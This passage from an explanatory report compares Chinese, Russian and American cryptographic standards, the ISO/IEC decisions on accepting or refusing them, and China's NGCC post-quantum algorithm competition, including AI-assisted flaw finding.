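- **Verifying:** t = 11 + 13 = 24, which is 5 modulo 19. The verifier computes 13G = (16, 4) and 5P = (10, 11), whose sum is (7, 11). Since 4 + 7 = 11, the signature is valid. If someone changes the message so that e is 5, the check gives 12 and fails.

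ECDSA, the American elliptic-curve signature standard, uses r = x and s = (e + rd) / k, so the hash enters s instead of r. Verifying an ECDSA signature requires dividing by s modulo n, while SM2 verification needs no division modulo n. In both schemes, a signer who uses the same k for two different messages reveals the private key, so a signing device needs a sound source of random numbers.

SM2 includes the public key in the hash, which helps protect against key substitution attacks. In these attacks, someone constructs a different public key under which an existing signature also verifies. SM2 resists them and ECDSA does not, according to Wang (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) in China and the Development of PQC in Tongsuo*. This could matter to inspectors who need to know which device signed a record.

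### Where did the SM2 curve come from?

The coefficient b is a 256-bit number that looks random. DiSSECT's *OSCAA SM2*, part of a Masaryk University project on standard curves, reports that the standard neither explains how its designers generated the curve nor states any security conditions for it. The Crypto++ software library's developers describe the original parameter document as a single page in Chinese. An appendix to the general part of the standard, *Public key cryptographic algorithm SM2 based on elliptic curves*, does describe how to generate a curve pseudorandomly and verify the result, but apparently nobody has published the data needed to run that check on the recommended curve.

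The American curves are only partly better. NIST published a 160-bit seed for P-256, its most widely used curve. Hashing the seed with SHA-1 produces a number that fixes b, a coefficient in the curve's equation, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the NSA supplied the seed and has never explained where it came from.

The NSA could have tried many seeds for P-256 until one produced a weak curve, as the BADA55 researchers did with their recipes, but it could not have aimed for a particular value of b. SM2's designers could choose b directly, so they could have built in even an extremely rare weakness. P-256 therefore gives outsiders more assurance, though neither country has shown that it had no freedom in choosing its curve.

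Anyone can check the SM2 curve for known weaknesses, since all its parameters are public. For instance, it has a prime number of points, which defeats attacks that split the problem into smaller ones. DiSSECT reports that China permits SM2 at all three levels of protection, including for state secrets, but this is hard to reconcile with the 2019 law, which treats the cryptography for state secrets as itself secret. If the report is correct, it would be good evidence that Beijing trusts the curve.

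A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, would recover d from P on any such curve, however honestly the designers chose it. An attacker could then forge a device's signatures and decrypt recorded traffic whose keys depended on SM2. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards cites the quantum threat as a reason it is now searching for new algorithms.

### Who has examined the Chinese algorithms?

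| Target | Rounds or steps broken | Time | Ideal cost | Year | Team | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM4, linear | 25 of 32 | – | 2^128 | 2022 | Chinese | Fu and Jin |
| SM4, linear | 24 of 32 | 2^122.6 | 2^128 | 2017 | Chinese | Tse and colleagues |
| SM4, differential | 23 of 32 | below earlier 23-round attacks | 2^128 | 2025 | Chinese | Li and Sun |
| SM3, collision | 20 of 64 | practical | 2^128 | 2013 | Austrian | Mendel and colleagues |
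| SM3, preimage | 30 of 64 | 2^249 | 2^256 | 2011 | Chinese | Shen and colleagues |
| SM3, preimage from the first step | 30 of 64 | 2^251 | 2^256 | 2013 | Chinese | Wang and Shen |

Tse and colleagues summarise 21 studies of attacks on SM4, about two thirds of them by Chinese teams. The foreign studies, from countries including South Korea, France, Finland and Belgium, all date from 2007 to 2010, and Chinese researchers have set the records since then.

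This is nearly the reverse of the Russian situation, where foreign teams found the attacks that determine Kuznyechik's security margin. Chinese researchers can clearly publish attacks on weakened versions of their own standards, which is reassuring, but that doesn't show they could publish a break of the full cipher. An American agency would probably want more recent analysis from outside China before relying on SM4.

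China's record on disclosure is better than Russia's but not good. Neither country's specification explained its S-box. SM4's inventor helped publish the formula for his in 2007, and it uses a familiar technique. Outsiders had to reconstruct Russia's S-box, π, which its designers still describe as the product of a random search. The Chinese algorithms still contain a few unexplained numbers: four words in SM4's key schedule, SM3's starting state and the SM2 curve. Outsiders have found no suspicious pattern in them comparable to the one in π. China could remove much of the remaining doubt by publishing how its designers chose these numbers, if the records still exist.

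## When have international standards accepted or refused a rival's algorithm?

Since 2006, ISO/IEC has rejected ciphers from China, Russia and the United States. It has also accepted several Chinese algorithms, including the cipher used in a Chinese Wi-Fi standard it had earlier rejected. It has accepted a Russian hash function and signature scheme, but no Russian cipher. In most of the rejections, the sponsors had not answered experts' questions about the design.

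| Year | Algorithm | Body | Decision | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | WAPI, a Chinese Wi-Fi security system using the cipher SMS4 | ISO/IEC | Refused | Closed development, secret components |
| 2010 | Russian elliptic-curve signature | ISO/IEC | Accepted | – |
| 2011 | GOST 28147-89 | ISO/IEC | Refused | Attacks on the full cipher |
| 2011 | ZUC | 3GPP | Accepted as an option | Reviewers found flaws, designers fixed them |
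| 2018 | Simon and Speck, from the NSA | ISO/IEC | Refused | Poor design rationale, distrust of the NSA |
| 2018 | SM2, SM3 and Streebog | ISO/IEC | Accepted | Nobody requested Streebog's full design rationale |
| 2019 | Kuznyechik | ISO/IEC | Refused | Unexplained structure in the S-box |
| 2020 | ZUC | ISO/IEC | Accepted | – |
| 2021 | SM4, formerly SMS4 | ISO/IEC | Accepted | China supplied the design documents |

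### What does a listing mean?

An ISO/IEC working group on cryptography meets every six months to discuss drafts, and national standards bodies vote between meetings, with one vote per country. The rules call for consensus, meaning that no important party sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. If consensus is in doubt, two thirds of the votes may be enough. Many countries have no cryptographers to send, so they abstain or approve by default. Ashur and Luykx, who both took part in the group as experts, complain in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that this puts the burden of proof on those who object.

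The resulting block cipher standard, ISO/IEC 18033-3, lists ciphers without requiring anyone to use them. Its 2010 edition has seven, including AES, the Japanese Camellia and the South Korean SEED. The later addition of SM4 changed nothing for American federal agencies, which still need cryptography that NIST has validated.

States still seek a listing, partly because of trade law. World Trade Organization agreements urge regulators to follow international standards and presume that rules based on those standards comply with trade law. Ashur and Luykx give this as the main reason to seek an ISO listing. A listing therefore helps a country require its own algorithm at home and weakens other countries' case for blocking products that contain it, although the agreements have exceptions for national security.

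### WAPI and the secret cipher

In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, whose cipher was still a state secret. Foreign firms could get the technology only through Chinese partners. Intel and others objected, according to InformationWeek. In 2004, after American officials raised the matter with Vice Premier Wu Yi, China agreed not to make WAPI compulsory.

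China then sought international approval. A meeting in Germany in early 2005 ended in a quarrel over which version of the proposal was under discussion. In October China submitted a revised version for a fast-track vote, to be held alongside a vote on 802.11i, an AES-based Wi-Fi security standard from the IEEE, an engineering body based in the United States.

China declassified SMS4 in January 2006, about two months before the vote closed, but other parts of WAPI remained unpublished, according to a Stanford presentation (Ellinger, 2006). In March, 22 per cent of the voting members supported WAPI, while 86 per cent supported 802.11i. Members' comments mentioned the closed development process, the undisclosed algorithms and WAPI's apparent incompatibility with existing Wi-Fi. Some also complained of intense lobbying during the ballot. The Chinese group behind WAPI blamed Intel for the defeat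 and said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*.

The vote is weak evidence about SMS4 itself, because WAPI was competing with a standard that manufacturers already used and might have lost even if the cipher had been public from the start.

China also distrusted the rival standard. In 2009 its national body at ISO said that 802.11i would not become a Chinese national standard because of its "security loopholes and structural weaknesses". China submitted WAPI again that October, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, most of the votes in January 2010 were in favour. The cipher had been public for four years, so secrecy was no longer the main complaint. The main opponents, the American and British standards bodies, now worried that a separate standard would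 diverge from the IEEE's work. Despite the favourable vote, WAPI apparently never became an international standard.

### GOST and ZUC in 2011

GOST 28147-89, the Soviet cipher, had a good reputation when Russia proposed it for the ISO list in 2010. *Security Evaluation of GOST 28147-89 In View Of International Standardisation* (Courtois, 2011) quotes a 2010 statement that it was still unbroken after 20 years of attempts. The working group had a first draft in January 2011. Isobe presented his attack on the full cipher in February, and Courtois published more attacks while countries were voting. ISO rejected GOST that year. In the programme of 29C3, a hacker congress in December 2012, Courtois described his own results as instrumental in the decision.

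These attacks broke GOST only in theory, but the key order they exploited proved hard to repair. Russian cryptographers later proposed GOST2, a version with a new key order. Ashur, Bar-On and Dunkelman (2017), in *Cryptanalysis of GOST2*, broke this version too, again only in theory, with an attack that takes 2^237 encryptions instead of 2^256.

ISO has been more lenient with ciphers already on its list. In 2015 the Japanese cryptographer Yosuke Todo published an attack on the full version of MISTY1, one of the seven ciphers in the 2010 edition, and other researchers soon cut its time to about 2^70. That is far less time than any attack on GOST takes, although the MISTY1 attack needs all 2^64 possible blocks. ISO/IEC still confirmed the standard without revision in September 2025.

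ZUC entered the 4G mobile standard the same year ISO rejected GOST. The standard already offered AES and SNOW 3G, a stream cipher based on a Swedish design, but China wanted a domestic algorithm for its own networks. Cryptographers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed ZUC and built two algorithms on it, one to encrypt messages and one to authenticate them.

3GPP relied on SAGE, a group of algorithm experts at the European standards institute ETSI, to evaluate the proposal. Two outside teams examined ZUC in the first half of 2010. One was British, and the other included Vincent Rijmen, the co-designer of AES. The specification then went out for public comment, and outsiders found two flaws within months.

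The more serious one, which a team led by Hongjun Wu in Singapore presented in December 2010, was in ZUC's start-up. Before producing any output, a stream cipher mixes its key with a public starting value that changes for every message, so that the same key gives a different keystream each time. ZUC's main register holds 31-bit numbers and calculates modulo 2^31 − 1, so 0 and 2^31 − 1 represent the same number. During start-up, ZUC XORed two such numbers and replaced a result of 0 with 2^31 − 1, but the XOR could also produce 2^31 − 1 directly. Two different internal states could therefore become the same, which could erase the difference between two starting values.

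When that happens, ZUC encrypts two messages with the same keystream. An eavesdropper who XORs the encrypted messages removes the keystream and gets the XOR of the two texts, which is often enough to reconstruct both. For about one key in 43,000, Wu's team had to try only about 10,000 pairs of starting values to find a repeated keystream. A second version of the attack worked for every key but needed about 2^54 starting values. After finding a repeated keystream, it could recover the 128-bit key in about 2^67 steps.

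French researchers found the other flaw, in the authentication algorithm. Given one message and its authentication code, they could predict the code for a related message under the same key and starting value, with a 50% chance of being right. With a good 32-bit code, a guess should succeed about once in four billion attempts.

The designers fixed both problems in a new version in January 2011. For the start-up flaw, they replaced the XOR with addition modulo 2^31 − 1, which never merges two different states. 3GPP approved ZUC that September. Phones and base stations have to support AES and SNOW 3G, but support for ZUC is optional, and the network chooses an algorithm that both ends support. A phone can therefore use ZUC in Shanghai and AES in Berlin. According to the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, ISO/IEC added ZUC to its stream cipher standard, 18033-4, in a 2020 amendment.

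Reviewers had found faults in the complete designs of both GOST and ZUC, and ZUC's were arguably more practical to exploit. But ZUC was still a draft, so its designers could change it before anyone depended on it, whereas GOST had been a standard for 22 years by 2011.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two families of ciphers for small devices in 2013, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. The United States proposed them to ISO in October 2014, after NIST had told the NSA to seek outside review. The timing was poor because documents leaked by Edward Snowden had recently revived suspicion of Dual_EC_DRBG, which ISO had already standardised.

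Only four countries answered the working group's first call for opinions. Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway, both American allies, opposed them. Two members of the NSA's design team became the project's editors, so they were responsible for resolving objections to their own work.

Most of the objections were about the missing design rationale. The NSA had not explained how it chose the ciphers' number of rounds or which attacks it had tried. At a meeting in Jaipur in 2015, one of the editors argued that providing a rationale was not the designers' job. Participants also recall that the head of the American delegation called Dual_EC_DRBG the "elephant in the room" and said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on.

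The editors did compromise on block size, and by April 2017 they had dropped every version with a block shorter than 128 bits. Some of those versions had blocks of only 32 or 48 bits, which leak information even sooner than Magma's 64-bit blocks. The change addressed a real objection, but it also removed the versions that best showed how small and fast the ciphers could be.

Countries voted on the draft three times. Not counting abstentions, the results were 15 to 8 in favour (about 65 per cent), 15 to 7 (about 68 per cent) and 14 to 8 (about 64 per cent). Only the second vote reached two thirds.

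Before that second vote, in June 2017, the NSA finally published a rationale. It said the ciphers had an average security margin of about 30 per cent, and never less than 25. Experts in the group tried to check this from the NSA's own figures. The version of Simon with a 128-bit block and key has 68 rounds. The NSA said that the best single pattern an attacker could follow covered 37 rounds, and that the combined effect of many patterns might extend this by 50 per cent, to about 56. Adding the usual extra round at each end for key guessing leaves about 10 of the 68 rounds, a margin of only 15 per cent.

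The NSA replied that 50 per cent had been a very conservative upper limit and lowered it to 25 per cent, which brings the margin back to about 29 per cent. The NSA may have been right, but it did not publish the analysis behind either number. At the Berlin meeting in late 2017, the editors also declined to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later found, or whether it knew of others.

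The NSA did assure ISO elsewhere that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. It added that it had certified the versions with a 128-bit block and a 256-bit key for American national security systems. The NSA could truthfully say this while knowing of better attacks on reduced-round versions, which the experts had asked about. The assurance also rested on the agency's word, and many of the experts no longer trusted the agency.

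In Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project to standardise the NSA's ciphers, four wanted another ballot and four abstained. The group said that it did not understand the ciphers' security well enough, and that its decision was not a judgement on their quality. Nobody had come close to breaking them. Ashur and Luykx blame an erosion of trust. They also argue that few users needed new ciphers, since AES suits most purposes and ISO had already standardised other lightweight ones. Ashur and Luykx were not neutral, but it is hard to dispute that the NSA refused to explain its numbers.

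A different part of ISO accepted both ciphers seven months later. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO published them in November 2018 for use with radio-frequency identification tags, the small wireless labels on goods. Similarly, according to Dunkelman, China took a proposal for evaluating quantum key distribution systems (which share keys using light particles) to a neighbouring group after the cryptography group turned down its proposal on quantum key distribution. An ISO number therefore does not always mean that ISO's cryptographers approved the algorithm.

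### Why Streebog passed and Kuznyechik failed

Japan had asked about Kuznyechik's S-box before most of the others. A draft discussed in New Zealand in 2017 had an empty subsection, which Japan suggested removing. The editor said the subsection should have contained the S-box, but the text had been lost in the conversion to PDF. When the table appeared in a later draft, Japan asked how the designers had generated it, and they answered that they had chosen it at random. According to Yoshida and Hammell, the Japanese delegate Kan Yasuda recounted this in Tel Aviv in April 2019, three months after Perrin identified the S-box's TKlog structure.

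ISO/IEC's project record lists the draft amendment for Kuznyechik as deleted on 13 December 2018, before the TKlog paper. The deletion was probably administrative, because ISO had merged Kuznyechik and SM4 into one revision of the whole block cipher standard, and delegates in Tel Aviv discussed that revision as an active project.

Denmark, Austria, Britain, the United States, France and Germany all wanted an explanation or more time. The Russian delegates argued that the rules were changing to their disadvantage. Grigory Marshalko pointed out that ISO still listed SHA-1, despite its known collisions, as well as mechanisms with no clear origin. Nobody had shown an attack on Kuznyechik. His point about consistency was fair, and the later confirmation of MISTY1 supports it. But a committee can reasonably ask more of a new cipher than of one already in use, since refusing a new cipher breaks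 no existing products.

The group agreed on a six-month study, run jointly by Shishkin and Krenn. The Russians had suggested asking only whether anyone had a real attack. Daniel Bernstein insisted on also asking how likely the structure was to arise by chance, and the final list included that question. China's delegate, Limin Liu, accepted the delay to SM4 but did not want it extended, and asked for a way to separate the two ciphers.

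In Paris in October 2019 the group cancelled the joint project. Dunkelman says that Russia could have tried to revive its part at the next meeting, which was planned for St Petersburg but moved online during the pandemic. Kuznyechik did not return, and ISO/IEC lists the revision as abandoned. Technical Committee 26 does not include the cipher in its list of international standards.

ISO/IEC published SM4 alone, on 22 June 2021, as an amendment to the 2010 standard. The text now refers to "eight different block ciphers" instead of seven (ISO/IEC, 2021). Kuznyechik's draft would also have raised the number to eight, according to *BS ISO/IEC 18033-3:2010/Amd 1 Kuznyechik*, a notice from BSI, the British standards body. Dunkelman says that the Chinese were very open about SM4 and supplied all the design documents without being asked, and that the cipher had received more public scrutiny.

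Streebog has the same S-box as Kuznyechik, yet ISO/IEC published it in October 2018 in its hash function standard, 10118-3, together with SM3. The main reason seems to be timing. The working group had not requested a full design rationale for Streebog, and the S-box's TKlog structure was still unknown. Researchers had already published two partial descriptions of the S-box, so the delegates could have asked more questions. But the group had cancelled Simon and Speck over a missing rationale in April 2018, and that dispute may have made it stricter only in time for its review of Kuznyechik.

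Streebog was already in a published standard, so it would stay there unless the group acted to remove it. Britain wanted to consider removing it if the explanation proved inadequate, but the French delegate noted that the group had no procedure for putting a standard in "quarantine" while it investigated. The objection that stopped the Kuznyechik draft therefore left the identical component in Streebog untouched. This makes little cryptographic sense, especially as the component's structure raises more open questions in Streebog than in Kuznyechik.

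### Chips and web traffic that carry both

Some products support several nations' algorithms because manufacturers have to sell the same computers in countries with different rules. One example is the trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records hashes of the software a computer loads at startup. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes its specification. The older version, TPM 1.2, relied on two American algorithms, RSA and SHA-1. China objected to depending on these algorithms, restricted the chips and developed its own equivalent using the SM algorithms.

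TPM 2.0, from 2014, no longer fixes the algorithms. Manufacturers choose from a registry that includes SM2, SM3 and SM4 as well as RSA, SHA-256 and AES. A chip can keep parallel records of the same start-up, one with SHA-256 and another with SM3. ISO/IEC adopted the specification in 2015, and China and Russia both voted for it. China still did not trust American algorithms, but the consortium had made it possible to replace them.

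TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, works similarly. A browser sends a list of the algorithm combinations it supports, and the server picks one. Three documents, published in 2021, 2022 and 2023, describe how to use the Chinese algorithms with the current version of TLS and the Russian ones with the current and previous versions. They are "informational" and came through the independent stream, which lets people publish in the IETF's document series without the IETF's approval. The Chinese document states that the IETF does not endorse using these algorithms with TLS 1.3. Dolmatov's English description of Kuznyechik has the same status.

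Publication is the easiest form of acceptance to get. One of the Russian documents appeared in March 2022, a month after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Publication gives each combination an agreed identification number and lets independent programmers write compatible software, but it doesn't mean any major browser will support it.

### What separated acceptance from refusal?

The evidence best supports disclosure of the design as the reason some algorithms were accepted and others refused. The same committee considered SM4 and Kuznyechik in the same project during the same months. China had explained SM4's design, Russia had not convincingly explained Kuznyechik's S-box, and only SM4 was accepted. But disclosure was not always necessary. ISO/IEC accepted SM2 in its signature standard, 14888-3, in 2018, although nobody has explained the origin of SM2's recommended curve. Unexplained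 choices seem to have mattered mainly when delegates noticed them and the sponsor could not give a satisfactory answer.

Outside analysis helped ZUC win acceptance but led to GOST's rejection. The ability to revise a design may matter as much as the number of attacks on it. ZUC's designers changed their algorithm within weeks, whereas the Russians thought it was too late to change their S-box. A state that brings a finished standard to a negotiation will also have trouble revising it.

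Optional use probably makes acceptance easier, since a country that distrusts an algorithm can ignore it. But Simon, Speck and Kuznyechik would also have been optional, so a lack of choice does not explain why they were refused. WAPI is the only case where the dispute was partly about an attempt to make an algorithm compulsory.

Politics played a role, but countries did not always vote with their allies. Germany and Norway opposed the American ciphers, and Russia supported them. Russia's complaint of bias over Kuznyechik doesn't fit well with ISO/IEC's other decisions. ISO/IEC had accepted Russia's elliptic-curve signature in June 2010, and it published the Russian key-changing method CTR-ACPKM on 22 February 2021, sixteen months after the Paris decision. The distrust of the NSA after Dual_EC_DRBG was more specific and had more to do with the agency's conduct than its nationality.

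These are about ten cases, and they are not independent. Ashur and Dunkelman helped break GOST2, and both questioned the Russians about Kuznyechik. Ashur also took part in the dispute over Simon and Speck, and much of the detailed public record of that dispute and of the Paris decision comes from them and their colleagues. If other people had been involved, one or two results might have been different. ISO made all of its decisions in these cases before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, after which cooperation with Russia became harder.

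A larger difference from these votes is that in a treaty on AI between two states, each would have a veto and would have to rely on the algorithm they chose. ISO can list an algorithm over a rival's objection if enough other countries approve, and the rival can then ignore it. None of the decisions here required a government to rely on a rival's algorithm.

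## How are China and Russia choosing their post-quantum algorithms?

China is running an international competition, the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC). It published 119 proposals in September 2026 and has not yet chosen any winners. Russia is developing its candidates inside Technical Committee 26, with little foreign involvement. Some leading Chinese cryptographers worry about the extra structure that makes the American standard ML-KEM compact, and they want lattice schemes without it. A quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 supports their worry in theory, but it is far too slow to threaten ML-KEM.

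### China's first competition

China held a National Cryptographic Algorithm Design Competition in 2018, and its public-key track encouraged post-quantum designs. According to Yuchen Wang of Ant Group, the first prizes in that track went to two schemes called Aigis, one for encryption and one for signatures, and to LAC, another encryption scheme. All three use structured lattices. The second prizes went to AKCN, SIAKE, a key exchange version of LAC, and Scloud, the forerunner of the unstructured scheme Scloud+.

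LAC, one of the prizewinners, also entered NIST's post-quantum competition but was eliminated after the second round. SIAKE, another prizewinner, relied on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. In 2022 two Belgian researchers found a fast attack on the underlying problem and used it to break SIKE, a similar NIST candidate, in about an hour on one processor core. China had not adopted a national post-quantum standard by March 2026, when Wang Xiaoyun, who led the design of SM3, said that one was likely within three years. Chen (2026), in *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years*, reports that she expected finance and energy to switch first.

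### The rules of NGCC

The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards launched NGCC on 5 February 2025, with separate tracks for public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. It asked for comments on draft rules for the first two tracks, then published the final rules on 9 October and began accepting proposals. Designers could enter new algorithms until the end of April 2026 and update their entries until 30 June. They had to e-mail each proposal and post a printed copy to Beijing. By March 2026 the institute had not yet invited proposals for block ciphers, which quantum computers threaten less than public-key algorithms.

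The institute's security requirements are unusually high. *DTRU* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that public-key algorithms need versions with 128-bit, 256-bit and 512-bit security, and may also have a 384-bit one. ML-KEM's three versions aim at roughly 128, 192 and 256 bits, so it would need a new, larger version to qualify. The institute may want the 512-bit level as a safety margin against quantum computers, which can search 2^N keys in about 2^(N/2) steps.

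The institute first checks that each proposal meets the formal requirements. Expert groups it has set up then compare the candidates' security, performance and other features. The institute has promised a status report after each round. It encourages new theories and structures, and has not fixed the number of winners. Its March 2026 presentation doesn't identify the experts. In the Chinese text, the institute also reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms and their implementations, but the English text beside it omits this.

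NIST has also altered winning designs. In 2013 it proposed lowering some security levels of Keccak, the winner of its hash competition, but dropped the plan after cryptographers objected. The objections succeeded because NIST disclosed the change before it took effect. If the Chinese institute modifies a winner, outsiders will need time to study the new version, since attacks that failed during the competition might succeed against it.

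### Can outsiders take part?

The launch announcement invited submissions and comments from around the world. Guilin Wang (2025) forwarded it to NIST's post-quantum mailing list in *China has just released "Announcement on Launching the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)"*. John Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, asked in reply whether the programme would have public discussion lists, recorded workshops and published evaluation reports, as NIST's projects do. He later asked whether the institute would publish the comments it received, because he normally comments only in public. Wang had no connection with the institute, and nobody in the discussion could tell Mattsson the answer.

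The institute has since dealt with some of this. It published feedback on the issues raised about the draft rules, and in March 2026 it promised mailing lists for public review. More importantly, it published the proposals themselves, so outsiders could test them and publish attacks without anyone's permission. Outsiders can still see less of how the judges will weigh those findings.

Mattsson also criticised the draft's technical rules. They required twice as many bits of security against preimages as against collisions. NIST had required the same in its own hash competition, which he said people now see as a mistake. He noted that the draft measured attacks only by time and not by memory. By that measure, an attack that needs 2^140 units of memory, like the one on seven rounds of Kuznyechik, looks more practical than it is.

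### The first months of attacks

Researchers began attacking the candidates immediately. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted search found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and that other researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second. After three days, researchers had published 104 findings.

A team from Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China counted 556 findings in the first two months. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that the team credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 of these, 25 of which the team rated critical. A model from the Chinese company Z.AI contributed to 56 of the 63. The Shanghai AI Laboratory said that researchers using its model had found weaknesses in three proposals and told the designers.

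The 556 findings average almost five per proposal, but they do not mean that most of the designs are broken. Programmers can fix a bug in sample code without changing the algorithm, whereas a flaw in the mathematics may make the algorithm unusable. It is also normal for some designs to fail early. NIST accepted 69 post-quantum candidates in 2017, and researchers broke several of them within weeks. Two others, SIKE and the signature scheme Rainbow, lasted until 2022 before researchers broke them.

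The quick results give foreign governments some reason to trust an NGCC winner, because they show that outsiders can examine the candidates and that researchers in China will publish flaws in Chinese proposals. With AI tools, a few months of testing may also reveal more than it did in 2017. But the algorithms that survive this round will still be very new, and a tool that finds coding errors quickly may not help find a deep mathematical weakness.

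### What some of the new designs rest on

Zou and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai designed DTRU, a KEM, in response to the Chinese call, but they do not say whether they submitted it. One of them, Yunlei Zhao, had co-designed AKCN, which won a prize in the 2018 competition.

DTRU belongs to the NTRU family, which dates from the 1990s. An NTRU public key is the quotient of two secret polynomials with small coefficients, and an attacker must find small polynomials with the same quotient. The recipient recovers a wrapped secret with some errors, which DTRU corrects using a code built from E8, an exceptionally dense arrangement of points in eight dimensions. Better error correction lets the designers use smaller keys and messages. Zou and colleagues report that DTRU is 7 to 27 per cent more compact than Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, and up to 1.32 times faster.

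*SM4th and uBlockith* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds signatures from Chinese block ciphers instead of lattices. The private key is a cipher key, and the public key is a block of text and its encryption under that key. To sign a message, the signer produces a proof, tied to that message, that they know a key that encrypts the first block to the second. The proof does not reveal the key.

The security of SM4th depends on SM4 and a hash function, not on the algebra behind public-key schemes such as SM2. Published attacks on reduced-round SM4 don't help a forger, because they need an enormous number of blocks and the forger sees only one block and its encryption. uBlockith uses newer Chinese ciphers because it targets 256-bit security, and SM4's 128-bit key is too short for that.

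Li and colleagues took this method from FAEST, a signature scheme that uses AES. FAEST is one of nine candidates left in NIST's search for additional signatures, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). In the shortest version of SM4th, the public key and signature total 3,850 bytes, compared with 3,938 for the equivalent version of FAEST. SM4th is about as fast as FAEST on an Intel processor with built-in SM4 instructions, but it can take about three times as long on a Chinese Hygon chip. uBlockith is three to four times slower than FAEST. Li and colleagues present both schemes as research and do not mention NGCC.

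A team from China, France and the Netherlands designed a variant of the "sponge", the hash construction behind the American SHA-3. A sponge keeps a large internal state, XORs each piece of the message into one part of it and scrambles the whole state with a fixed permutation. The rest of the state is called the capacity. Anyone can run the permutation backwards, so an attacker can work from both ends and find a second preimage in about 2^(c/2) steps, where c is the capacity in bits. SHA-3's state has 1,600 bits, so an ordinary sponge of that size has less than 800-bit security against this attack.

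The team fixes this by XORing the old state into the new one after each scrambling step, so that nobody can simply run the step backwards. Streebog's compression function uses the same idea. The change needs some XORs and memory, but no extra calls to the permutation. According to 国科大密码学院 (2026), the cryptology school of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, using SHA-3's permutation gives up to 1,024-bit resistance to preimages and second preimages, which fits the Chinese call. The school doesn't mention a formal entry. The 1,024-bit figure also suggests that the institute kept the two-to-one rule that Mattsson disliked, since a hash of that length gives 512-bit security against collisions.

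### Why some cryptographers avoid structure

ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and Scloud+ all hide a secret in equations that contain small errors. For example, suppose the secret consists of the numbers x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The public key contains two equations:

2x + 7y ≈ 8

11x + 4y ≈ 1

The exact results would be 7 and 2, so each published value is off by one. An attacker who ignores the errors and solves the equations gets x = 9 and y = 1, which is far from the secret. Real schemes have hundreds of unknowns. Cryptographers call the problem of finding the secret despite the errors "learning with errors", or LWE.

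FrodoKEM and Scloud+ use a large table of multipliers with no pattern. ML-KEM divides its table into blocks of 256 × 256 numbers, and the first column of each block determines the other 255 columns by rotation and changes of sign. In ML-KEM's smallest version, 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 numbers in the table.

Both ML-KEM and FrodoKEM send a short seed from which the whole table can be regenerated. ML-KEM's structure makes the rest of the public key smaller, because one multiplication with a 256 × 256 block gives 256 related values, each of which can hide one bit of the secret the two parties want to share. FrodoKEM lacks that structure, so it has to use eight private vectors side by side. Its smallest public key contains 640 × 8 numbers of 15 bits, or 9,600 bytes, plus a 16-byte seed. ML-KEM's smallest contains 512 numbers of 12 bits, or 768 bytes, plus a 32-byte seed.

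The following sizes are in bytes and come from Yuchen Wang. HQC, which NIST chose in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM, uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

| KEM | Basis | Public key, lowest level | Ciphertext, lowest level | Public key, highest level | Ciphertext, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Structured lattice | 800 | 768 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| HQC | Structured code | 2,249 | 4,497 | 7,245 | 14,485 |
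| Scloud+ | Unstructured lattice | 7,200 | 5,456 | 18,744 | 16,916 |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattice | 9,616 | 9,720 | 21,520 | 21,632 |

At the lowest security level, an exchange with Scloud+ takes 12,656 bytes, about eight times as many as ML-KEM but about a third fewer than FrodoKEM. Scloud+ is also around 1.3 times faster than FrodoKEM at wrapping and unwrapping a secret. Its extra bytes compared with ML-KEM would burden a website that opens millions of short connections, but they hardly matter for a fixed link that sets up a new key once a day.

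Wang Xiaoyun argued in March 2026 that this tradeoff is worthwhile. She said that standards based on algebraic lattices "have some degree of security degradation", and that structureless algorithms "basically do not have this problem". She helped design Scloud+, so she was partly recommending her own work. But many cryptographers outside China share the concern. An international team designed FrodoKEM, and Germany's information security agency recommends it as a conservative choice.

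Of the Chinese lattice KEMs since 2018 that Yuchen Wang lists, all but Scloud+ use structured lattices, as does DTRU. These designs do not support Chen's report that Chinese post-quantum cryptographers, unlike most of their foreign colleagues, have focused on unstructured lattices. Chinese researchers disagree about whether to use structured lattices as much as researchers elsewhere do.

### Does the structure help an attacker?

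Designers had reason to worry about lattice schemes before 2026. In 2014, the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ disclosed that it had developed a lattice scheme called Soliloquy and abandoned it after finding a quantum attack that exploited its algebraic structure. The attack did not carry over to ML-KEM, because Soliloquy was much more rigidly structured.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the kind of structure ML-KEM uses. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found the algorithm. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which assesses such discoveries.

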